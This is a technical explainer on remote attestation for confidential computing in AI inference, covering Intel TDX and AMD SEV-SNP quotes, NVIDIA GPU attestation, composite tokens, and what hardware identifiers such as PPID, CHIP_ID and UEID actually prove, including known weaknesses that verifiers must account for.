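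Intel signs both editions, so an operator who supplies the collateral might choose the more lenient one. Beekman (2025) writes in *Act now* that clients relying only on Intel's root certificate could not previously tell the editions apart. This mattered less when the editions were at most six weeks apart, but the gap grew to six months for the March 2024 patch round and 12 months for the November 2024 round. Beekman works for Fortanix, a security company that raised the problem with Intel and sells products that address it. In April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of edition numbers, which lets a client refuse patch data numbered below its chosen minimum.

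Intel can also get the patch data wrong. In May 2025 the early edition required a full firmware update for some machines when a microcode update should have been enough, so sound machines looked worse than they were, as the forum moderator Scott_R_Intel explained in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*. An error in Intel's verification library was riskier for clients because it could omit advisories about the TDX module. Intel said the status labels were still correct, but a client that rejected machines with particular advisories could have accepted one by mistake. Intel fixed the library in late 2025.

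### Why the measurement needs source code behind it

A match in step 7 shows only that the server started with the program the provider chose, and that program could still record every prompt. To rule this out, someone has to read the source code and rebuild the program from it. Ordinary builds often give a different hash each time because compilers insert details such as the time or a folder name. A reproducible build removes these variations.

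Google's firmware does not meet this standard, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, in which an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual compares the large cloud providers. Google lets anyone download the finished firmware, but it has not published the source code and builds the firmware with internal tools that outsiders do not have. The customer in the tutorial can confirm that her VM started with Google's firmware, but she would have to reverse-engineer the firmware to find out what it does.

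Measured code can still act on unmeasured input. When a VM starts, the host gives it ACPI tables, which describe the hardware and can contain small programs for the VM's kernel to run. The BadAML attack, published in 2025, uses these programs to read and change the VM's private memory, and the security company Edgeless Systems reproduced it on an AMD SEV-SNP machine. Intel's TDX firmware can measure the tables into a runtime register. But the Ritual engineer found that Google publishes no signed values for them, so a customer has nothing official to compare the register with. An operator could therefore run code of its choice in a VM whose MRTD is correct.

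Cohere describes a more open arrangement for its encrypted product, with open-source code that builds reproducibly and expected measurements published as signed releases. On AMD machines, the customer's proxy accepts a release only if its signature ties it to the official release process and to a public log. The log makes it hard for Cohere to approve a special build for one customer without leaving an entry that others can see. A customer who doesn't rebuild the code herself still relies on others to do so and to speak up if the hashes differ.

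### What changes when a service checks the quote

A client that accepts an attestation token avoids most of this work. It checks one signature and reads the results, without having to understand each manufacturer's format or keep collateral up to date.

Intel Trust Authority applies new patch data as soon as Intel publishes them, and its tokens include the patch status and date, so a client can still apply its own policy. The client has to read the token as well as verify its signature, because Intel can issue a validly signed token that lists policies the machine failed to match. Cohere avoids this risk because a machine that fails its policy gets no token.

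Google runs a similar service, Google Cloud Attestation, and maintains the reference values and policies itself. Other Google services can act on its tokens, for example by releasing a stored secret to a VM that has passed. A client can check a token with a public key it looks up, or offline with a root certificate.

Clients check freshness differently when they receive a token instead of a raw quote. With Google's service, the client and server can agree on a nonce, which the server passes to the service and the client later checks. In Cohere's set-up for Intel machines, Intel Trust Authority supplies the challenge, so the client relies on the token expiring within minutes.

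This simplicity requires the client to trust the service's signing key, its software and staff, and its judgement of which machines are acceptable. A client that uses Intel Trust Authority to check a TDX machine already relies on Intel's root certificate, but it must also trust Intel to run an online service. An intruder who obtained the service's token-signing key could approve a server that has no TEE.

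Google and Microsoft run both the servers and the services that check the quotes. A customer who wants a TEE to exclude her cloud provider would have to trust that same provider's check if she relied on its service. The Ritual engineer calls Microsoft Azure Attestation a proprietary black box whose signature the customer has to trust because she can't independently verify the hardware's claim.

Google Cloud customers can avoid Google's checking service by using open-source tools to fetch the raw report. A raw quote is less useful on Azure, where Microsoft puts its own software layer, called a paravisor, inside the TEE. On a TDX machine, MRTD measures this paravisor, not the customer's operating system. The paravisor reports on the operating system separately, through a simulated security chip. Microsoft has published the paravisor's source code, but the Ritual engineer says nobody can reproduce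 the build and match it to what is running.

A customer who checks quotes herself doesn't have to trust an intermediary, but the software she uses can still have flaws, as dcap-qvl did. A verification service could have the same flaw, and its customers would have more trouble noticing. A customer who mainly distrusts her cloud provider is better off checking the raw quote with a well-tested library than relying on that provider's token. If she has nobody to maintain the library, Intel's token may be safer.

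### Trust in the certificate authority

The checks on a raw quote end at the manufacturer's root certificate. A PCK or VCEK certificate is the manufacturer's assertion that a public key belongs to a genuine processor, and the client has to trust this assertion because it cannot test it. Whoever controls the key that signs these certificates could generate a key pair on a laptop, certify it and use it to sign quotes. Those quotes would pass all seven steps, even though the key existed in no chip. Web browsers use public logs to help expose website certificates that should not exist, but the procedure for chips includes no such log.

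An attacker with a false certificate still has to divert the customer's traffic to another machine, or have the cloud operator do it, because the certificate does not give access to a VM that is already running. A government with authority over both the manufacturer and the operator could try to compel both. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the Ritual engineer imagines the US government doing this with national security letters, which are secret demands for records. But the law limits these letters to certain customer records, such as phone companies' billing records, so the government would probably need another legal power to demand a signing key.

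The engineer's scenario involves handing over the chips' own keys, so it matters which secrets the manufacturers keep. Intel documents some of this. It stores platform keys for directly registered servers, and someone who obtained them could forge quotes. According to Intel, such a key alone is not enough to decrypt data that an enclave has saved, because the encryption also depends on another value unique to the platform. Intel also says in a support article that it generates each processor's Root Seal Key at random, burns it into the chip and then removes all traces of it from its own systems. Customers cannot confirm that Intel deletes these keys.

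The evidence that manufacturers keep other secrets is indirect. Intel can issue PCK certificates for single-processor SGX machines that nobody has registered, so it has presumably kept some key material from the factory. AMD's certificates for unreleased firmware suggest that it does something similar.

The Ritual engineer goes further and claims that Intel and AMD "almost certainly retain" the root key material for every processor they ship, and that a government could force them to disclose the signing keys. The engineer calls this speculative. The claim about retained keys is also too broad, because Intel says it discards the shared keys of servers registered indirectly. To recover the PCK of such a server, someone with a factory secret would still need the encrypted copy in the server's firmware.

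A government could order the manufacturer to certify a new key, which would require none of these retained secrets. The manufacturer would need only its certificate-signing key, which it must keep to issue any certificates.

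## How does a GPU attest itself, and what ties it to the processor's quote?

While a model runs, its weights and the prompt are unencrypted in the GPU's memory. Neither an Intel quote nor an AMD report has a field for the GPU, so a customer who checks only the processor's evidence learns nothing directly about the chip that does most of the computation.

NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In this mode, the GPU blocks the host from accessing most of the GPU's memory and control registers, encrypts its traffic with the VM, and signs a report about its own firmware and settings. The mode works only with a confidential VM on an Intel or AMD processor. The VM runs the driver that controls the GPU and holds all the data before it reaches the GPU.

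### The GPU's keys and certificates

Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University analyzed the H100's confidential mode as far as they could from outside. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) explains that NVIDIA burns a Device Identity Key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. Nobody can change this key afterwards, and only a security processor inside the GPU can use it.

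When the GPU starts, permanent boot code loads the first piece of replaceable firmware and authenticates it. The GPU then derives a second key pair, the attestation key:

`attestation key = f(fused secret, firmware measurements)`

The GPU's attestation key changes with its firmware, much as AMD's VCEK does. But AMD issues a certificate for each VCEK, while the GPU certifies its own attestation key by signing it with its identity key. NVIDIA should therefore have to certify each GPU only once.

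The chain has five certificates. The GPU supplies the Attestation and Device Identity certificates, and the driver supplies the Provisioner, Model and Root certificates above them.

The GPU signs its report with the attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. It also gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware. The records do not cover the model's weights or the programs that the GPU runs on them. Both come from the confidential VM, so any evidence about them has to come from the VM's measurements.

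The GPU also refuses to run firmware without a valid NVIDIA signature. However, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) point out in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, an earlier version of the study, that signed firmware can still have vulnerabilities and that NVIDIA may have withdrawn it. The report shows a verifier which firmware version is running.

### How a verifier checks the report

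The verification software can run inside the confidential VM. For an H100 it works as follows:

1. It collects the certificate chain and replaces the root certificate with its own local copy, because a compromised driver could have supplied a false one.
2. It checks the signatures in the chain and asks an online NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests a report that includes a nonce and checks the signature with the Attestation Certificate.
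4. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report and downloads the matching reference files from NVIDIA. These files, called Reference Integrity Manifests, list the approved measurements. Each file has a certificate chain of its own, which the verifier completes with another locally stored root.
5. It compares the measurements in the report with the approved values. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.
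6. If everything matches, the VM's user can switch the GPU to its ready state.

Revocation is especially important for GPUs because their certificates may never expire in practice. A sample token in a guide by Intel (2026) gives 31 December 9999 as the expiry date for the GPU's certificate chain. NVIDIA's revocation service answers each query live, and the verifier can include a nonce in the query. An Intel client, by contrast, can work from a list that is several weeks old.

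A customer can run the verifier herself instead of accepting NVIDIA's verdict on the GPU. She still relies on NVIDIA for all the outside information in this procedure, including the root certificates, revocation answers and reference files.

### What NVIDIA's service returns

NVIDIA will also do the check itself. NVIDIA launched its Remote Attestation Service for the H100 in July 2023. The service returns one signed token with the overall result and another for each GPU or switch. In version 3 of the format, NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 claims for each GPU, mostly on these subjects:

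| Subject | What the claims cover |
|---|---|
| Report | Whether the signature is valid and the nonce matches |
| Certificates | Whether they are valid, expired or revoked, and the reason for any revocation |
| Reference files | Whether the service could fetch them, and whether their signatures and versions are right |
| Measurements | Success or failure of the comparison |
| GPU | Model, driver and VBIOS versions, secure boot, debug status and the UEID, a permanent identifier |
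| Connections | Links from the GPU to switches (optional) |

A customer who reads only the overall result could miss important details, such as the separate warning that NVIDIA has put a certificate on hold. Version 1 tokens listed the measurement records that did not match, but version 3 tokens show only whether the whole comparison succeeded.

None of the 31 claims identifies the processor or VM using the GPU. The token is evidence that a genuine GPU with approved firmware answered a challenge, but not of where that GPU is.

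### The encrypted session between the VM and the GPU

The GPU connects to the rest of the server through PCIe, a standard link for add-on devices. NVIDIA treats this link as untrusted because the operator could tap it. When the VM starts the GPU, the driver and a control processor on the GPU perform a handshake using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up secure channels. They agree on a master secret and derive all their other keys from it. Gu and colleagues counted 44 derived keys on the H100: six for the control processor, six for a security processor and 32 for the engines that copy data in bulk.

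A Hopper GPU cannot read the VM's private memory. By design, the VM encrypts the prompt and places it in a staging buffer, which is ordinary memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies the encrypted data and decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory. Results return by the same route. Each channel keeps a counter that changes with every message, so the host cannot replay an old message.

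The GPU does not encrypt this protected region. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA relies on a firewall to keep the host out, because the memory chips sit in the same sealed package as the GPU. To read the memory directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside, an attack that NVIDIA leaves out of its threat model. The processor's memory modules, by contrast, are separate parts, and the processor encrypts the VM's data in them.

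The customer takes no part in this session, since her own encrypted connection ends in the VM. She can send a nonce, have the VM pass it to the GPU and receive a signed GPU report in return. But the report doesn't show that this GPU shares session keys with this VM. Only the VM's software can confirm that, because it carried out the handshake. *PAL*M* (2026), a paper on attesting properties of large generative models, similarly assumes that the connection to the GPU is untrusted by default and that the VM itself has to obtain the GPU's attestation.

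The customer's trust in the GPU therefore depends on the processor's quote. She needs to confirm that the measured software checks the GPU and sends it no data if the check fails. This software is large. In *SoK*, a 2026 survey of TEEs for accelerators, Wang, Huang and colleagues counted 1.4 million lines of code in NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver, of which about 9,600 deal with confidential computing. The driver runs inside the VM, so a serious flaw anywhere in it could expose the prompts.

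An attacker who can forge the processor's quote can therefore attach a genuine report from a GPU that is not involved in the request. Researchers have demonstrated this with GPU evidence from another computer.

### What composite attestation adds

Composite attestation combines evidence from the processor and the GPU. In Intel's version, client software collects a TDX quote from the VM and reports from up to eight GPUs, then sends them to Intel Trust Authority. Intel checks the quote and forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's service, which returns a token. Intel checks that token's certificate and includes the token in its own. If NVIDIA's service is down, the customer gets no token at all. Intel now offers a local GPU verifier that reduces this dependence but still needs NVIDIA's reference files and revocation responses.

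The customer receives one token instead of two, but she still has to read both the GPU and TDX results in it. In Intel's sample, the GPUs pass with an overall result of true, but the TDX machine's status is OutOfDate. Wang and colleagues also object that this arrangement gives the processor's manufacturer access to information about the GPU, including its identifier.

Putting two results in one token does not alone connect the two chips. One way to connect them is to send both the same challenge, which rules out an old GPU report, but an operator could forward the challenge to a GPU in another building. A better method is to put the GPU's report into the processor's quote. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that does this through the quote's report data field. In practice, that field would have to hold a hash that covers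 the GPU's report, the nonce and the public key.

The quote then shows that a VM with a given measurement had this GPU report when it requested the quote, so an operator can't swap in a different report later. The customer still has to establish from the VM's code that the report came from the GPU that will process her prompt, and not from a file someone supplied.

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are trying to standardise the result of such checks. Their Internet-Draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), proposes a common token format for confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The token has separate parts for the TDX platform, the VM's operating system and each GPU, along with a temporary public key that the customer can use to send secrets to the VM. The draft is a work in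 progress, and its July 2026 version expires in January 2027.

In the draft, the customer releases secrets only if the verifier has found every component trustworthy and bound to the others. An optional claim, `ear_all_submods_bound`, records whether the components are provably bound, as true, false or unknown. The draft does not define a test for binding, so two verifiers could use different standards and both report true. In the sample token from the May version, the claim is set to true, but the VM and the GPU have different nonces. One nonce could be a hash of something that includes the other, but a customer couldn't tell from the token.

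The same sample, though only an illustration, shows how much the result depends on the verifier's policy. Its overall status is "affirming", the favourable result, even though Intel's patch status is OutOfDate and the verifier found no reference values for the GPU's fuses and some of its firmware. A customer who read only the overall status would miss both facts.

Kostal and colleagues also assume that the hardware stays the same after set-up. The token describes the machine as it was when the verifier collected the evidence, so the platform has to block later changes, such as plugging in another GPU. They further assume that no GPU shares the customer's secrets or other confidential data with another GPU. A model that is too big for one GPU can't run under that assumption.

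### Groups of eight GPUs

Servers for large models often contain eight GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast links. On Hopper servers, four chips called NVSwitches route this traffic. NVIDIA normally places the links and switches outside the trust boundary, so GPUs have to encrypt the data they send each other, which slows some workloads. NVIDIA therefore created a second mode for Hopper, Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the VM but not traffic among the GPUs.

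The difference matters to a customer who wants protection from the operator, since the operator has physical access to the links. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attack could compromise this data. The reply was yes, but it added that an attacker might have trouble finding equipment to decode the traffic because NVLink is proprietary. That may deter a casual intruder, but it's a much weaker assurance than encryption.

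To attest the whole group, a tool counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each one is in the right mode. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the remaining steps. The tool collects and checks evidence from all the GPUs, does the same for the switches, and then checks that the devices are connected as expected. If they are, it sets the GPUs to ready. The tokens could support the connection check, because a GPU's claims can list its links to switches and, according to NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims*, a switch's claims can list its links to GPUs. The check should then detect a genuine GPU from another server, because its links would lead to different switches.

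The example output in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* covers eight GPUs and four switches. The tool generates one nonce for the GPUs and another for the switches, so no shared nonce links the two sets of evidence. The procedure also does not use a processor quote. The tool displays the results to whoever runs it, so a remote customer has to trust the VM's software to run it properly and act on the results.

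### What outsiders could establish about the H100

NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel driver but keeps the GPU's firmware and much of the other software closed. Gu and colleagues worked around this by modifying the open drivers to record what passed through them, intercepting calls to an encryption library, and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks. They used one H100 at a time, in confidential VMs on an AMD SEV-SNP server. Some basic facts remained uncertain. For example, NVIDIA assigned attestation to one security processor in its patents and to another in a talk.

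One experiment tested the firewall in front of the GPU's control registers. Acting as a hostile host, the researchers read the whole 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned an error, but the host could still read values from 1,042 fields, or 0.02%. NVIDIA has said that some registers must stay accessible for managing the GPU. It has not documented what they all do, so the researchers could not determine whether any of the exposed fields leaks something important.

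They also examined six routes by which data and commands travel between the VM and the GPU:

| Route | Finding |
|---|---|
| Commands to the control processor | The GPU and driver encrypt the contents but leave most metadata readable; a host might reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The contents are encrypted, but timing can reveal the size of a transfer |
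| Reports of memory faults | The contents are encrypted, but the host can see when a fault occurs |
| Shared management of memory addresses | Some queue data is unprotected, although signatures on the commands limit what an attacker could do |
| Erasing of GPU memory | The host can read the commands and tamper with the signal that erasing has finished |
| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on the GPU | Unknown, because the software is closed |

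None of these findings exposed a prompt or a model's weights, but prompts and weights travel by the CUDA route, which the researchers could not assess. They saw the CUDA software fetch encryption keys but could only reason about how it should use them.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) monitored the decryption library while a newer GPU sent 8.25 GiB of data to a VM. They recorded 17,505 calls that decrypted 8.44 GiB. This is what one would expect if the GPU encrypted all the data, but it doesn't rule out smaller leaks. Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA and recommended that it encrypt the remaining metadata and hide the timing differences.

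### Blackwell and later hardware

The biggest change in Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, is that the GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic, so a provider can spread a model over several GPUs without sending unencrypted data between them. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, tested a TDX server with eight B200 GPUs. Running a large model in confidential mode reduced throughput by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With standard software and unsuitable settings, the loss was 30 to 40%, so a provider who tries the feature without tuning might conclude that it's too slow. They measured only speed and assumed the design was secure.

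Traffic between the VM and a Blackwell GPU still goes through staging buffers. The planned replacement, Trusted I/O, would let an approved GPU read and write the VM's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. Trusted software on the processor's side, such as Intel's TDX module, would check the GPU's identity and measurements and pass the evidence to the VM, which would make the final decision on whether to admit the GPU. The processor's hardware would then limit access to the devices assigned to that VM. This would tie the GPU to the processor more firmly than a handshake by the driver alone.

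Trusted I/O needs support from the processor, the GPU and the operating system. Gu and colleagues found that version 590 of NVIDIA's driver still offered only staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more to follow. The IETF draft allows for both methods through a claim that records the purpose of a GPU's attestation. The sample token sets this claim to "CC-Bounce-Buffer"; a bounce buffer is another name for a staging buffer.

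NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 GPUs and 36 processors in one rack. NVIDIA says it is in full production, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every bus in the rack, including NVLink. In the abstract of a talk at the CC Summit in June 2026, NVIDIA described it as a challenge to attest dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system. NVIDIA makes both the GPUs and the processors in this rack, so a customer may have to rely on a single manufacturer for evidence about both.

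### Other companies' accelerators

Wang and colleagues reviewed 51 designs for accelerator TEEs and found that only NVIDIA, Huawei and the British chip company Graphcore had deployed complete attestation on specific products. Of the 44 accelerators used in those designs, 34 had no attestation at all. That figure overstates the gap in current data centres, because the 44 include old gaming cards, phone chips and simulated devices. But they also include AMD GPUs and early versions of Google's TPU, neither of which had attestation from its manufacturer.

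AMD plans to build Caliptra, an open-source design for a hardware root of trust, into future GPUs. Outsiders could then inspect the design of the component that establishes the GPU's identity, which they cannot do with NVIDIA's. Until those GPUs are available, a provider that runs its models on an accelerator without attestation can still give customers a valid processor quote, but not signed evidence about the accelerator.

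## What is a chip's unique identifier, and what does proving it establish?

An Intel or AMD quote usually comes with a number that identifies the hardware, either in the quote or in the certificate used to verify it. NVIDIA's tokens contain one for the GPU. These numbers can prove less than they seem to. On current Intel servers, for example, the number does not identify a chip, and the machine's owner can get a new number by changing a setting and registering the server again.

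### A serial number, a certificate and a key

The simplest identifier is a serial number that software reads from the machine and passes on. Inside a VM, software usually sees the hardware description that the hypervisor supplies, so the operator can make up the number. The program that reads the number can also report a different one. A serial number helps a technician find a faulty server, but a remote customer can't tell whether the number she receives is real.

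A manufacturer can sign a certificate that ties a chip's identifier to a public key. Nobody can then change the identifier without invalidating the signature. But certificates are not secret. AMD runs a web service that returns the VCEK certificate for a given chip identifier and set of firmware version numbers. Someone without any AMD hardware could download the certificate for someone else's processor and present it as their own. The certificate would be genuine, but it would only show that AMD had certified a chip with that identifier.

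An impostor can't sign with the private key that matches the certificate, so the customer sends a nonce and checks the signature on the reply. The evidence is that signature rather than the identifier, which is a label the manufacturer has attached to the key.

AMD's hardware gives this evidence directly because the VCEK signs the report. On Intel hardware, the attestation key signs the quote, but the identifiers are in the PCK's certificate. The PCK may have certified the attestation key months earlier. The customer has fresh evidence that someone holds the attestation key, and older evidence that the key was on the platform with that identifier.

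A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in most PCs and many servers, needs a different method because its endorsement key is normally used for decryption, not signing. The verifier encrypts a secret with the public half of the key, and only a TPM with the private half can recover the secret and return it.

An AMD report signed with a cloud company's fleet key is weaker evidence of which chip produced it. The report can still contain a CHIP_ID, but the signing key doesn't belong to a single chip, so the customer has to trust that AMD's firmware filled in the field correctly.

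### From the key to the silicon

A valid signature shows only that someone used a key. To conclude that a particular chip produced the signature, the customer has to assume that the manufacturer has not misused or lost any copy of the key it kept, and that nobody has extracted the key from the chip.

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that each SGX processor has two root keys, one for attestation and one for encrypting stored data, and that Intel stores a copy of the attestation root key. For a single-processor machine, Intel uses this copy to calculate the PCK and issue the certificate, so both Intel and the processor can compute that PCK. Intel's ability to certify machines that nobody had registered already suggested this, and the paper confirms it.

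Intel acknowledges that attackers with physical access can extract SGX attestation keys, and a copied key produces signatures as valid as the original's. The customer can't detect a copy by sending more challenges, because whoever holds the copy can answer them all. Her conclusion about the chip therefore depends on the key never having been copied, which she can't verify.

### Keys from manufacturing variation

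A physically unclonable function (PUF) is another source of keys. No two chips come out of a factory exactly alike, and a PUF turns the tiny differences into a secret. One common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and most cells in a given chip settle the same way every time. A few do not, so the chip uses stored correction data to recover the same pattern at each start, then derives a key from that pattern.

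This way, the chip doesn't have to store the key while the power is off, so an attacker who opens it and examines its fuses won't find the key there. The manufacturer doesn't need a copy either, since the chip can generate its own key pair and reveal only the public half. Somebody still has to certify that public key in the factory, before the chip reaches anyone who might substitute a different key.

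PUFs are built into commercial chips such as Microchip's PolarFire and AMD's Zynq UltraScale+, both of which customers can reconfigure for their own circuits. An international standard, ISO/IEC 20897, covers PUFs' security requirements and testing. Although they are called "unclonable", some PUFs can be predicted or copied. In 2010 Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues used machine learning to predict the responses of several PUF designs, though not the memory type. In 2013 Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues physically altered a second chip so that its memory cells reproduced the pattern of the first.

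Replacing the fused secrets in Intel's processors or NVIDIA's GPUs with a physical unclonable function (PUF) would make some ways of stealing a key harder, but a signature would still prove only that the signer has the key.

### What each identifier names

The main identifiers differ in what they name and how long they last. In the table below, "platform instance" is Intel's term for a server with a particular set of shared keys.

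| Identifier | What it names | Where it appears | Where it comes from | Who can read it | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel PPID | The processor package on early single-processor SGX machines; otherwise a platform instance | PCK certificate | The PCE generates it | Anyone with the certificate; on the machine, enclaves the owner permits | A new platform instance |
| Intel PIID | A platform instance | Platform manifest; PCK certificates for machines with shared keys | The server, before Intel registers it | Anyone with the certificate | A new platform instance |
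| AMD CHIP_ID | A processor package | Attestation report; VCEK certificate, as hwID | A random number on Turin chips; a longer identifier on earlier ones | Anyone with the report or certificate, unless the operator hides it | Replacing the processor |
| NVIDIA UEID | A GPU | Attestation token | NVIDIA has not explained this in its list of claims | Anyone with the token | Nothing, if NVIDIA follows the standard |
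| TPM endorsement key | A TPM, as a separate chip on the board or as firmware in the processor | Endorsement certificate | A secret seed in the TPM | Software with access to the TPM, and anyone it sends the key to | Replacing the TPM or its seed |
| Intel Unique Platform ID | A whole computer, usually a business PC | A certificate of its own | A fused value plus data from the computer's maker | Administrators, if the feature is on | Refurbishment |

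Intel protects the PPID on the machine but not in the certificate. According to Intel, the owner decides which enclaves may read the PPID. Software that requests a certificate must encrypt the PPID so that only Intel's service can read it. But the certificate itself must contain the PPID unencrypted (Intel, 2020), and the certificate is usually included in the quote. The PPID and the PIID in these certificates are each 16 bytes long.

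The table leaves out the 16-byte platform identifier in the header of a TDX quote. The Quoting Enclave generates this value, and Intel notes that it is not a hardware identifier.

AMD shortened its identifier from 64 bytes to 8 with the Turin chips, and describes the new version as a random public serial number. The report's CHIP_ID field is still 64 bytes, so on Turin a client uses only the first eight. If AMD drew the numbers at random and never checked for duplicates, the chance of at least one match among *n* chips would be roughly:

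`P ≈ n² / 2^65`

For ten million chips, that's about 1 in 370,000. Even if two chips did match, they would have different secrets and therefore different keys.

The Unique Platform ID belongs to a separate system and is not used in a TDX quote. Intel writes that the ID cannot change during a device's life, but also that refurbishing the device can update it. This seems to be because the ID has several parts, including a shortened hash of a certificate that Intel fused into the chip at its factory, a 32-byte label that the computer's maker can set, and a refurbishment counter with a maximum of five. The whole ID can therefore change even though the certificate hash stays the same.

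Clearing a TPM before selling the computer doesn't change its endorsement key, because an ordinary clear keeps the seed the key comes from. In a cloud VM the TPM is often simulated, and its endorsement key then identifies a virtual device rather than a chip.

### The permanence rule for UEIDs

RFC 9711, the Internet Engineering Task Force's 2025 standard for attestation tokens, defines a Universal Entity ID (UEID) as an identifier for one individual manufactured device, or part of a device, rather than a model or product line. It must be unique across all manufacturers and industries, and it must never change. A manufacturer can use a random number of at least 128 bits or build the UEID from certain existing identifiers, such as a phone's IMEI. Whoever receives a UEID must not try to interpret its parts.

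The same standard defines a semi-permanent version, the SUEID, which may change at events such as a sale or a factory reset. Intel's PIID resembles an SUEID more than a UEID.

The standard's rule applies only to manufacturers that follow the standard. NVIDIA's tokens use the standard's name for the claim, which implies that the value is permanent. Version 1 tokens also contained the GPU's UUID, another identifier for the individual device, but versions 2 and 3 list only the UEID. A customer who receives only the token must rely on NVIDIA's statement that a GPU with this UEID proved it holds its key.

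### Factory resets on Intel servers

A platform instance begins when the processors in a server generate their shared keys. Intel's *Attestation Services* lists Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 as the processors its registration service covers. TDX runs on these processors, so for TDX customers the PPID probably identifies a platform instance.

This applies even if the server has only one processor. On Intel's developer forum, a user called brenzi reported that a cloud provider had replaced a server's damaged motherboard but kept its single Xeon processor. Afterward, the service could no longer open its encrypted data. Someone replied that the data depended on random platform keys, and that the encrypted copies of those keys had been in the old board's memory. The server had become a new platform instance, even with the same chip.

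A factory reset has the same effect without new hardware. The owner selects it in the server's firmware settings, and the firmware deletes all the encrypted copies of the shared keys. At the next start, the processors generate new keys, and the operator has to register the server again. Intel says this is useful for recycling machines.

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard by three Intel engineers, states that a reset establishes a new PIID. The PPID should change too, although Intel is less explicit about it. Intel defines the PPID as the identifier of a processor package or a platform instance. A reset creates a new instance, and Intel's registration service returns a PPID for each new instance. The PPID stays the same on the early single-processor machines, which have no shared keys to reset.

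Each processor package also has its own 128-bit registration identifier, the PRID, which should survive resets. The processors sign the platform manifest with keys derived from their own fused secrets, so Intel can presumably tell when an apparently new platform contains old processors, but a customer can't tell this from a quote. Benny_Intel's *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, posted on the same forum, announced a tool for extracting identifiers that Intel released in 2026. The tool can read PIIDs from quotes, certificates and manifests, but PRIDs only from manifests.

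### Replacing a processor

In a server with several processors, the owner can replace one without losing the platform instance:

1. The firmware finds a processor that has no valid copy of the shared keys. It turns SGX off and prepares a request to add the processor.
2. The operator sends the request to Intel's registration service. The service checks that the new processor is genuine, that Intel hasn't revoked it and that it suits the existing platform. It then issues a membership certificate.
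3. The operator restarts the server. The microcode checks the certificate and a signature from the new processor, and then gives it the shared keys.

The server cannot produce quotes between the first and third steps. Afterwards it has its old keys, so its PPID and PIID should be unchanged. An owner could apparently replace every original processor by repeating the procedure, and customers would still see the same identifiers.

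The certificate contains a flag called Dynamic Platform, which shows whether the owner can add processors to the platform. A customer who wants the identifier to stand for a fixed set of processors can refuse certificates with this flag set.

The table below shows what Intel's definitions imply for servers with shared keys. Intel states the result directly only for the PIID after a factory reset.

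| Event | Shared keys | PPID and PIID |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch | The server adds a key for the new patch level | Same |
| Removing a processor or moving it to another socket | Same | Same |
| Replacing a processor through Intel's service | Same, and now on the new processor too | Same |
| Replacing a processor with that option turned off | New | New |
| Factory reset | New | New |
| Replacing the motherboard | New, because the copies are on the old board | New |

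Johnson and colleagues require that a processor moved to another server not keep using the first server's keys. Normally it can't, because the encrypted copies of those keys stay on the first server. An owner might try copying them to the new server. The person who replied to brenzi doubted that this would recover stored data, because the keys that encrypt the data also depend on other values, but did not discuss whether the server could attest under its old identity.

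### What a proven identifier supports

The basic use of an identifier is to recognize the same hardware again. If two AMD reports pass all the checks and have the same CHIP_ID, the customer can conclude that the same processor signed both. She needs the identifier because the VCEK changes with the firmware, and the hwID in the two certificates connects the old key to the new one. With Intel, a match shows that the platform instance is the same, but not necessarily that all its processors are.

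Identifiers also let a customer count machines. One server can pose as dozens by running dozens of confidential VMs, each with its own network address and encryption key. This is called a Sybil attack. If ten valid reports have ten different CHIP_IDs, at least ten AMD processors signed them, though the provider may well have more that didn't take part.

Counting Intel servers takes more care, because the owner can reset a server between quotes and have it counted twice. Challenging all the servers at once is safer than collecting quotes over several weeks, since a server uses only one set of platform keys at a time and has to restart to change it.

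A client can also refuse a chip it knows is bad, for example because its key has leaked. A blocklist of identifiers is better for this than a list of certificates, because the same chip has a different certificate for each patch level. Standard revocation lists can't single out one AMD chip, because they identify certificates by serial number and AMD gives every VCEK certificate the serial number zero. The client may therefore need its own blocklist for AMD hardware.

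The owner of an Intel server could escape a client's private blocklist with a factory reset. Intel can prevent this by revoking the processor itself, because its registration service then rejects any platform that includes that processor. A client that discovers a bad server should therefore both block it and report it to Intel.

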